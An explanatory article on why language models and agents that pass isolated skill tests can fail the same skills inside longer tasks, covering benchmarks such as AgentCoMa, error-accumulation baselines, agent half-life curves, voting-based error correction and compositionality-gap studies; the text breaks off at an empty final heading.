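# Capability failures that appear inside larger tasks but not in isolated questions, and why evaluations can miss them

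## What it means for a skill to fail inside a larger task

People now use language models for jobs that take hundreds of steps as well as for single questions. A model may answer a short question correctly and still get the same point wrong when it comes up in the middle of a longer job.

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, in which every question combines one step of everyday knowledge with one step of arithmetic. In one question, a garage holds one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. All electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to say how many items that is. The benchmark also includes each step as a separate question.

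| Version | What the question contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense part | The five kinds of tool without their numbers, and the rule about electrical items. Which items go into the cabinet? | Power drill, extension cords, leaf blower |
| Arithmetic part | The five kinds of tool with their numbers, and an instruction to store the drill, the cords and the blower. How many items go in? | 5 |
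| Combined question | The five kinds of tool with their numbers, and the rule about electrical items. How many items go in? | 5 |

A model that passes both parts can tell electrical tools from the rest and add one, three and one. If it fails the combined question, its answer may indicate what went wrong. An answer of 18 would suggest that it counted everything in the garage, an answer of 3 that it counted kinds of tool instead of items, and an answer of 2 that it left out the extension cords. The separate questions would not have revealed any of these mistakes.

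Alazraki and colleagues print in full one real failure of this sort, from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model of 2024. A fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes, and a user has, among other things, played basketball four times. When asked only which events qualify, the model counted two teams of five, too few to qualify, and left basketball out. When asked how many medals the user had earned, it counted the same two teams of five, but wrote that a session includes several matches and awarded four medals for basketball. Its addition was correct, but its changed judgement about basketball made the total seven instead of three.

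One wrong answer proves little, since the same model might do better on another attempt. The failure becomes interesting when success on whole questions is regularly lower than success on the parts would suggest, as Alazraki and colleagues found for the 61 models in their main comparison.

### Probes, embedded tasks and agents

An isolated probe is a short, self-contained question that tests one skill and starts from a clean state. Each part of the garage question is a probe. An embedded task is a larger job in which using the same skill is one of several things the model must do, usually without being told to. The combined garage question is about as small as an embedded task can be. Alazraki and colleagues left out tools, long sequences of actions and changing surroundings, and kept each step easy, so that any extra difficulty would come from combining the steps.

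Agents do most embedded tasks of practical interest. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight. The model relies on a harness, which some writers call a scaffold. This software supplies the model's prompts, runs its tools, passes the results back and keeps records between steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test measures the harness as well as the model. If an agent fails a job because its harness cut a file short, the failure may not reflect the model's skill.

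The context is all the text in the model's input at a given moment, including its own earlier output. In a probe, the context holds little besides the question. Hours into a job, it may hold the original request, dozens of files, a string of error messages and everything the model has written so far, or a shortened version of all this that the harness made to save room.

Suppose the garage question comes up inside a larger job, in which an agent is asked to order a weatherproof cabinet for the electrical tools in the household inventory, for under £200, with delivery before Friday. Sorting the tools is now one of perhaps thirty steps. The agent must also find the inventory, count the tools, look up their dimensions, search several shops and place the order, and an error at any step can spoil the result. The request contains no instruction to sort the tools, whereas the probe's question about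 which items go into the cabinet was itself a cue to do so. An agent that never considers which tools run on electricity will fail the job without having answered the sorting question wrongly.

The agent must also keep to a price limit, meet a delivery date and find measurements that are hard to locate on a shop's website, all at the same time. By the time it counts, its context contains its own earlier notes, and if one of them lists the hammers among the electrical tools, the agent may repeat the mistake. It may also have tidied the inventory file earlier and deleted a row that looked like a duplicate. Every later count then starts from a wrong file, however well the agent counts. Anthropic says agents are harder to test than single answers partly because they alter their surroundings as they work, so their mistakes can spread and compound.

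The number of steps alone is a poor description of such jobs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renamings in a codebase with a change that must be made in order to a database's layout, storage code, interface and the programs that rely on it. The renamings involve more work, but in the four-stage database change, a mistake in the layout affects every later stage.

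### Three explanations for the same failure

An agent that passes an isolated test of a skill may fail the larger task for three different reasons. Peng and colleagues argue that a success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these reasons, and they pair each one with a comparison that identifies it.

The simplest explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to fail. Each step is no harder than it would be alone, but all of them have to succeed. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of four independent repairs will complete all four only about 41% of the time. A tester can check for this by measuring the success rate of each step separately, calculating the rate this predicts for the whole task, and comparing it with the observed rate.

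Longer jobs may also contain harder steps. Where the probe used the words "power drill", the household inventory may give only a manufacturer's part number. That step is harder than the probe, so the agent's failure there isn't evidence that length was the cause. To rule this out, a tester has to match the steps for difficulty, ideally by giving the model the same inventory entry on its own. Difficulty depends on the agent, its tools and the feedback it gets. Peng and colleagues observe that the same change to a program may be easy when a failing test points to the fault, and hard when no feedback arrives until the end.

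The remaining possibility is that earlier work made a later step harder. The step and the model are the same as in the probe, but the context now contains many shop listings or a wrong note, or the inventory is missing a row. Peng and colleagues call this trajectory-induced degradation, where a trajectory is the sequence of an agent's steps and their results. They use the narrower term context rot when the accumulated text causes the degradation. Evaluators can test for this by running the job once with its full history and again with that history wiped, shortened or corrected.

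All three explanations may apply to the same long job that goes badly, so it is useful to look at one step at a time. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines three success rates for a step that depends on earlier ones. The first is the rate when the model works through the job unaided. For the other two, the tester supplies the results of the earlier steps, correct in one case and false in the other. The paper writes all three rates as P(X = 1 | do(A = a)), which is the probability that step X succeeds when the tester sets the earlier results to condition a instead of observing what the model produces.

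In the garage example, X is the counting step. Giving the model a correct list of electrical tools leaves it with essentially the arithmetic part of AgentCoMa. If the list wrongly includes the six hammers, a model that trusts it will answer 11, while a model that checks it can still reach 5. If the model counts well from a correct list but badly when it has to make the list itself, the problem is in an earlier step rather than in the counting.

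However, these repairs also change other things. Giving the model a correct list in a fresh prompt removes both the earlier mistake and the earlier text, so a tester must vary them separately to learn which caused the failure. Starting the agent at the counting step also tells it that counting comes next, which it would otherwise have had to work out. Peng and colleagues warn that revealing the goal of a stage changes what the agent knows, and that testers should not treat it as a mere reset. Similarly, the two parts of the garage example show that the model can sort and add, but neither tests whether it notices that it needs to sort.

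### Lacking a skill and using it unreliably

Whether a model that fails in this way "has" the skill depends partly on what "has" means. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Each can occur without the other. For example, a student who cheats can pass a test without knowing the material, and a very nervous student can fail despite knowing it well.

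Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for things that impair a model's performance but aren't part of the competence being tested. The format of a question may add an extra demand. A model may have too little room to work out the answer, like a student who can do a sum on paper but not mentally. Processes inside the network may also interfere with one another, as when memorised answers disrupt a general method for solving the problem.

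On this view, a model that fails the combined garage question may well have both skills. But if ideal conditions are defined generously enough, they can excuse almost any failure, and then saying that a model has a skill predicts little about what it will do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account from Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This account depends on what counts as trying. An agent that never sorts the tools, because nothing prompted it to, has arguably not tried.

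Bengio and colleagues tie capabilities to "specific conditions" in their glossary, which is probably the most workable choice for testing. A model can then be able to sort tools when asked to in a question, but unable to sort them while ordering a cabinet, without contradiction. This definition also fits practical use, because the person who wants the cabinet cannot remove the price limit or the awkward website. These are auxiliary factors if the aim is to find out what the model knows, but they are part of the job.

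Repeated attempts at the same job can reveal that an agent uses a skill unreliably. Imagine two agents that both succeed in 75% of their attempts at a set of jobs. The steady agent always completes the same three quarters of the jobs and always fails the rest. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of success on every job. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish such agents, and they propose a measure of consistency that can. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all jobs, where p is the share of attempts at a job that succeed. Over many attempts, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.25.

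The erratic agent's score also depends on how attempts are counted. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. Anthropic recommends pass^k where users need the same result every time. The erratic agent scores about 98% on pass@3 and about 42% on pass^3, while the steady agent scores 75% on both.

The steady agent clearly lacks something that its failed jobs require, but it may not be the skill that a probe would test. A model could sort tools correctly in all of a hundred probes and skip the sorting in all of a hundred orders. Repeating either test would show perfect consistency, so evaluators would find the failure only by comparing the two settings.

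Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. A shop owner who learns that a model sorts goods correctly 98% of the time knows roughly how often it will be right when asked to sort a similar list. The score does not measure whether the model will sort the goods when an order requires it, after an afternoon of other work. The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. If the model lacks the skill, the owner needs a different model or a person. If it has the skill but does not use it unprompted, one more line in the instructions may be enough. If ordinary errors are accumulating, the owner needs checks between steps, and if the earlier work in the session is interfering, the owner needs to start a new session. A low score on a long job can also mislead, because the model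 may have a skill that a short hint would bring out. When the skill is dangerous, underestimating it is a more serious error than overestimating it.

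## Theory: how much failure error accumulation alone predicts

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will fail almost half of all thirty-step jobs, even if no step becomes harder. Testing whether a larger task has impaired a skill therefore requires knowing how much failure accumulated errors alone would produce.

If a job has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it gets the first two right with probability p × p and all n right with probability p^n. For thirty steps at 98%, that is about 55%. The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that success at one step does not change the chances at another, and that the agent cannot repair an error, so a single error makes the whole job fail.

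Solving p^n = s for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, n = ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this number the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long. A short test can easily miss this difference. A model with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of answering 100 isolated questions without a mistake, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has a 90% chance, so both may get full marks. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can be slow on short benchmarks while it is fast on long tasks. They use the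 formula only as an illustration, and in their own experiments accuracy per step fell as a task went on.

### Predicting a whole task from its stages

Real jobs have stages of unequal difficulty, so Peng and colleagues multiply the measured success rates of the stages instead of raising one rate to a power. The tester first divides the job into stages with checkable results, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the final tests. For each stage i, the tester starts the agent from a prepared checkpoint at which all earlier stages are complete, and records the share of attempts that succeed, q_i. The product baseline is

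P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

An agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time should complete both 72% of the time. The tester then has the same agent do the whole job without interruption and records its success rate, P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

A residual of zero means that performance on the stages correctly predicted performance on the whole task. The residual is positive if the agent did worse than predicted and negative if it did better.

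For the four independent repairs mentioned earlier, the product baseline is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Peng and colleagues suppose that the agent completes all four only 10% of the time. The residual is then ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the baseline predicts. Accumulated errors would explain 59 percentage points of its 90% failure rate, and the other 31 need a different explanation.

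Because the residual is a logarithm, it can be divided among the stages. Let r_i be the success rate at stage i in uninterrupted runs where every earlier stage succeeded. The product of these rates is exactly P_observed, even if the stages affect one another, so the residual is the sum of ln(q_i/r_i) over all stages. Peng and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs, which correspond to the following success rates.

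| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Success during the full job | Contribution to the residual | Runs still correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 | 65 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 32 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 | 14 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 | 10 |

The third repair has the largest shortfall, but the cause may be earlier. Perhaps the agent renamed a function during the first repair. The tests for that repair still passed, so it counted as a success, but the code involved in the third repair relied on the old name. Peng and colleagues therefore treat a large term as a sign of where a mismatch surfaces, not necessarily where it began.

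The later rows also rest on less evidence, since only 14 runs in a hundred reach the fourth repair. Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty of the whole residual. With a hundred attempts at each repair and a hundred at the full job, the residual of 1.41 has a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.0. Almost all of this uncertainty arises because only ten runs of the full job succeeded. The true range is probably wider, because the formula treats all attempts as independent, and attempts at the same task are usually correlated.

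### Tasks and steps of uneven difficulty

The product baseline gives wrong predictions if the tester averages over tasks before multiplying. Suppose half of the tasks in a four-step set are trivial, with p = 1 for each step, and the other half have p = 0.6 for each step. Average accuracy per step is 80%, so the baseline predicts that the agent will complete 41% of the tasks. But the agent completes all of the trivial tasks and 13% of the others, or 56% overall.

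A tester who expected 41% would calculate a residual of −0.32 and might conclude that something about the full job had helped the agent. The same mistake would hide a real loss if the agent completed only 41% of these tasks when it should have completed 56%, because the residual would appear to be zero. Peng and colleagues avoid this by calculating a prediction for each task and then averaging the predictions.

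Uneven steps within a single task have the opposite effect. A task with two steps that the agent always gets right and two that it gets right 60% of the time also has an average accuracy of 80% per step, but the agent will complete it only 36% of the time, less than the predicted 41%. The tester has to multiply the success rates of the actual steps instead of using their average.

Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it works, even though its chance of failure at each step is constant within any task. In the mixed set, the agent fails 20% of all tasks at the first step. Of the tasks that reach each later step, it fails 15% at the second, 11% at the third and 7% at the fourth. The rate falls only because the hard tasks drop out early.

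### Recovery and interference

The formula p^n treats every error as final, but an agent that runs its program and sees a test fail can try again. Suppose the agent in the four-repair case notices half of its errors and gets one more attempt each time it does. Its chance of completing a repair rises from 80% to 88%, and its chance of completing all four from 41% to 60%. If it notices every error, its chance of completing all four is 85%.

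If a stage test allows the same second attempts as the full job, q_i already includes their benefit. The product baseline leaves out recovery across stages, such as when the final tests expose a fault from the first repair and the agent goes back to correct it. The full job may then succeed more often than its stages predict, which makes the residual negative. For jobs with many such loops, Peng and colleagues recommend simulating how the agent moves between checkpoints.

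Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, do this with a Markov chain. At any moment, the agent is in one of a few states, such as planning or reading a tool's output. Each state has fixed probabilities of leading to another state, to success or to final failure. The simplest case has only one working state. If the agent has a 30% chance of finishing the job on each turn, a 10% chance of ruining it and a 60% chance of carrying on, its chance of success is 30% within one turn, 48% within two and 75% eventually. Each additional turn the agent may take therefore makes success more likely, whereas under p^n each additional step the task requires makes it less likely.

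Tran-Truong and Le tested their method on seven simulated agent systems. For each system, they fitted a Markov chain to half of the recorded runs, and it predicted success over time in the other half to within about five percentage points. They left tests on recordings from standard agent benchmarks for later work. The method also requires the agent's next move to depend only on its current state, which may not hold when the agent's context is full of its own earlier mistakes.

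Tasks can also interfere with one another, which makes the whole harder than error accumulation alone predicts. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts and combined several unrelated ones in a single prompt. The model's accuracy on each question fell, which a formula that multiplies the separate success rates cannot account for. Error accumulation alone would make the model less likely to get every question right, but would not change its accuracy on each one. Claude Opus 5, a leading model of 2026, was about seven percentage points less accurate on difficult science questions when ten of them shared a prompt.

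### Do agents have a half-life?

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. The research organisation METR gives agents software tasks of different lengths and measures length by how long a human needs for the task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of this human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

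S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the length at which it succeeds half the time. T50 works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Nobody has to decide what counts as a step, because one sixty-minute task and six ten-minute tasks in a row have the same chance of success.

Under this hypothesis, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's, if the two are equally long. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of T50, and the length for 99% about a seventieth. Ord found that the predicted curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. The fit suggested to him that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

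A failure rate that changes during a task would contradict the hypothesis. If mistakes pile up and make later work harder, the rate should rise, and success on long tasks should fall faster than the half-life predicts. If the rate falls, an agent will do better than predicted on tasks longer than T50 and worse on shorter ones. Ord saw signs of a falling rate in the human results. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three.

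Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) favours a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), in which λ sets the time scale and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

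The choice of curve matters most where users need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR's preferred curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He concludes that such horizons are very uncertain.

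A well-measured curve cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. The mixed set of easy and hard tasks above would make the rate appear to fall even though it was constant within every task, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version for the log-logistic curve. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising failure rates within tasks could all produce exactly the same curve.

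Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. Two attempts give an agent twice as many chances to fail as one. If the failure rate is constant within each task, and tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty, the agent should succeed in both attempts as often as it completes a single task twice as long. In the mixed set, the agent succeeds in both attempts at a four-step task 51% of the time, and it would complete 51% of eight-step tasks of the same kind. If it succeeds in both attempts more often than it completes tasks twice as long, and the mix of difficulty is the same, the failure rate rises within tasks.

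Zhao applied the comparison to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate, and signs of a rising one for several of the strongest models in the data. But this result depends on the opening steps of a long task being no harder than the same steps in a short task, and that assumption failed in Zhao's experiments with two small open models. Long tasks may therefore become harder as they go on, or they may be harder from the start. A tester would have to check the agent's work at a fixed point partway through to distinguish between these explanations.

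### Correcting errors by voting

An agent can also do a long job reliably if something corrects its errors at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of completing it without a mistake.

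Their system requests each move in a separate prompt, which contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It repeats the request until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k votes, and any particular order of these votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w. Exchanging all the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1−p)^(w+k). The first probability is always (p/(1−p))^k times the second, whatever the value of w. These are therefore the odds in favour of the right answer, and it wins with probability

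1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k).

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Required lead, k | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one makes the longest job that is manageable about a thousand times longer, so the lead needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and solved the puzzle without an error.

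The method needs steps that are small enough to compare. The system counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly. This is easy when the answer is one move and the resulting position, but two good programs or reports will hardly ever match word for word. If each vote covered m moves, the model would have to get all m right to produce a correct vote, and the expected cost of running the system would grow exponentially with m. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what the steps were.

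The votes must also be independent, and the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. Some positions in the puzzle repeatedly led to the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong before it produced them. One move still took eighteen rounds of voting.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a much shorter puzzle in which voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. With thirteen pieces on each side, the solution takes 195 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. On those hard moves, more votes make the result worse. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes selects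 the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten does so less than 2% of the time. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with eleven pieces on each side and none with thirteen.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by isolating the steps less. When the votes on a move disagree, their system has the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and combines the answers for the disputed move. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of the thirteen-piece puzzles. They also found that GPT-5.2 could get some hard moves right after a series of easier ones, but failed on the same moves when a prompt began with them. A probe that starts at such a move underestimates the model, so a product baseline calculated from such probes will predict too much failure.

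## Experiments that test each step alone and then the steps together

Two-step questions such as the garage example are the simplest embedded tasks. If a model reliably passes both steps and still fails the whole question, combining the steps must itself be difficult. Researchers have looked for such failures since 2022, and the number they find depends a good deal on how they choose questions and count attempts.

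### From pairs of facts to pairs of sums

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that join two facts, such as the telephone calling code of a celebrity's birthplace. When a model knew both facts, it still failed the joined question about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more facts, but this failure rate barely fell. The gap narrowed when the models wrote and answered follow-up questions before giving a final answer, a method the researchers called self-ask.

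In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of school arithmetic word problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. They compared accuracy on the pairs with a two-stage product baseline, the product of the accuracies on the separate problems. Most models fell short of it, especially small, cheap and maths-specialised ones. Hosseini and colleagues attributed the shortfall to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem, and they ruled out leaked test questions as the cause.

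These two papers define the gap differently, and later papers add other definitions. Suppose a model answers 100 two-step questions. When it answers each step separately, it gets the first step right for 90 questions, the second for 88, and both for 80. It answers 50 of the full questions correctly, and for 44 of those it also got both separate steps right.

| Definition of the gap | Calculation | Result |
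|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues: of the questions with both steps right, the share with the whole wrong | (80 − 44) / 80 | 45% |
| Hosseini and colleagues: product of the step accuracies, minus accuracy on the whole | 79 − 50 | 29 points |
| Alazraki and colleagues: share with both steps right, minus share with the whole right | 80 − 50 | 30 points |
| Share of all questions with both steps right and the whole wrong | (80 − 44) / 100 | 36% |

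Papers even describe the 2022 definition differently. Alazraki and colleagues measure the gap as a difference in percentage points and credit that measure to Press and colleagues. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the original measure as the drop in accuracy from single facts to chains of facts. A "gap of 40%" in one paper may therefore be larger or smaller than a "gap of 30%" in another.

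### Sixty-one models on AgentCoMa

AgentCoMa, the benchmark with the garage question, has 180 test items. Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models on it, ranging from 1.5 billion to 141 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Median accuracy was above 85% on each step alone. At the median, models got both steps right in nearly 75% of cases when asked separately, but answered only 42% of the whole questions correctly.

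A closer analysis of 16 of the more recent models compared three benchmarks. These included Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions by Press and colleagues that each require combining two facts, and MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems that each require two calculations.

| Who answered | Benchmark | Both steps right alone | Whole question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, average | AgentCoMa | 80% | 51% |
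| 16 models, average | Bamboogle | 53% | 52% |
| 16 models, average | MultiArith | 98% | 97% |
| People without expert training | AgentCoMa | 78.9% | 82.8% |

On the two older benchmarks, where both steps are the same kind, the gap had almost disappeared. Models still failed many Bamboogle questions, but in over 80% of those failures they also lacked at least one of the facts. On AgentCoMa, by contrast, the models had solved each step on its own in about three quarters of their failures.

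Each model had one attempt at each question, so the steps and the whole questions were held to the same standard. The steps also behaved independently. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, got 93.9% of the everyday-knowledge steps and 96.1% of the sums right. If the errors were independent, it would get both steps right 90.2% of the time when asked them separately, and it did so 90.0% of the time. Ordinary error accumulation would therefore give about 90% on the whole questions, but the model scored 73.3%, the best result of the 61. Models trained to reason at length had gaps as large as the others, and self-ask, which had helped with pairs of facts, reduced the average gap only from 29 points to 27.

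Longer questions are a possible explanation, because a whole question contains numbers that the everyday-knowledge step leaves out. When Alazraki and colleagues added these numbers to the separate step, most models did worse, but by much less than on the whole questions. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), which may have lowered some models' scores. That is ample for a two-step sum, but perhaps not for a model that usually reasons at length. One such model, QVQ 72B, also dropped from 97% to 88% on MultiArith. But the limit cannot explain the gap in models that answer briefly.

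In the human comparison, each of the 45 participants answered 12 questions, and none saw both a whole question and its parts, so "both steps right" means that two different people each got one step right. If the same person had answered both parts, the figure could have been higher, but not above 84.4%, people's score on the harder step. The human gap would then be at most about two points.

### Closed models and the age of the evidence

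In an appendix, Alazraki and colleagues give preliminary results for eight models from OpenAI and Google. They do not report how often each model got both steps right, but multiplying the two step scores gives an estimate.

| Model | Everyday-knowledge step | Arithmetic step | Product | Whole question | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 60% | 41% | 28% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 55% | 68% | −13 |
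| GPT-4.5 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 68% | 3 |
| o1 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 60% | 7 |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 77% | 72% | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 84% | 90% | 76% | 46% | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 98% | 92% | 67% | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 86% | 71% | 15 |

The Google models show the same pattern as the open ones, and their shortfall shrinks from one generation to the next. The OpenAI models fit the pattern much less well, and GPT-4o did better on whole questions than its step scores predict. Alazraki and colleagues tested the OpenAI models on only 60 early questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 12 points. They may have used even fewer, since a score of 84% is impossible with 60 questions, while every OpenAI score in the table is possible with 25. Oddly, o1 also failed a fifth of the everyday-knowledge steps, which the designers meant to be easy, so some of those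 early questions may have been ambiguous.

The newest models in the table date from around the start of 2025. AgentCoMa is good evidence that models of that period, including large ones, had a composition gap, but it does not establish that the leading models of late 2026 still have one.

### Explanations from inside the network

When a language model has to answer a question that combines two facts without working through it in steps, it must find both facts in a single pass through its stack of layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models first identify the linking item, such as the birthplace, and begin to look up the second fact only in later layers. The remaining layers may no longer hold the knowledge they need. They tested this explanation by copying an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. In up to 66% of the failed cases,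 at least one such copy produced the right answer.

This account fits the success of self-ask, because a model that writes down the birthplace can start a new pass with that fact in its context. But the models in the AgentCoMa experiments wrote out their reasoning, so the timing of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

Alazraki and colleagues suggest instead that models treat the combined questions as pure arithmetic. They scored how much each neuron (a single computing unit in the network) contributes to the model's encoding of the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important neurons for whole questions overlapped by 39% with those for the sums but by only 3% with those for everyday knowledge. In a smaller model, GeneralReasoner 4B, the figures were 54% and 10%. The combined questions were also less predictable to the models than the separate steps were, which indicates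 that they resembled the training data less. The models may therefore have rarely seen this mixture in training and processed it as arithmetic, which was more familiar.

The neuron result may have a simpler explanation. In the garage example, the whole question and the sum have the same correct answer, 5, whereas the answer to the everyday-knowledge step is a list of tools. A method that traces the correct answer will probably find similar neurons for two questions with the same numerical answer, whatever reasoning produced it. Alazraki and colleagues did not report testing whether switching neurons on or off changed the answers, so their evidence is weaker than that of Biran and colleagues.

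They also measured how much attention Llama 3.1 8B gave to the question, rather than to its own earlier words, while it wrote its answer. The share was 70.8% for whole questions, 71.5% for everyday knowledge and 72.2% for sums. These differences are statistically significant, but a change of about one percentage point seems unlikely to explain why the model passes both steps on 68% of items and the whole question on 33%.

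### Checking that a model really knows the parts

A model may answer a factual question correctly once by luck, so Yu and colleagues (May 2026) set a stricter test for which questions to count. Their 390 questions concern dates and the order of events, and each depends on two to eleven facts. They count a question only if the model correctly answers several differently worded questions about every fact and also answers each sub-question correctly by itself. They then report the share of these questions that the model still gets wrong as a whole.

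The stricter test excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that would have qualified on the sub-questions alone, because the model's knowledge in those cases was unstable. Including them would have raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had almost equally stable factual knowledge, between 88% and 90%. When asked to put two events in order, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17 qualifying questions, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. Yu and colleagues link the differences to training. Qwen3-8B learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, and DeepHermes-3 learned by imitating written reasoning. But the models also differ in other ways, and the samples are tiny. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B could easily be due to chance.

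With six facts, all of the models that qualified often enough to measure failed at least two thirds of their qualifying questions, and with eight facts Qwen3-8B failed all 11. The type of question mattered as much as the number of facts. Given four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38% of questions about which event came next and 93% of questions that required ranking the events. This gap points to a limit of the design. Yu and colleagues tested whether the model knew each date but not whether it could sort a list of dates, so a model that knew the dates but was poor at sorting would pass every entry test and then fail the question.

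Most of these failures occurred because the models had to answer without reasoning in writing. When Yu and colleagues allowed written reasoning, failures fell to between a third and a fifth of their previous level. Reinforcement learning also helped. After they trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on chains of various lengths, failures on four-fact chains fell by 45 to 62 points, while knowledge of the individual facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to chain lengths not used in training.

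### Staged hints

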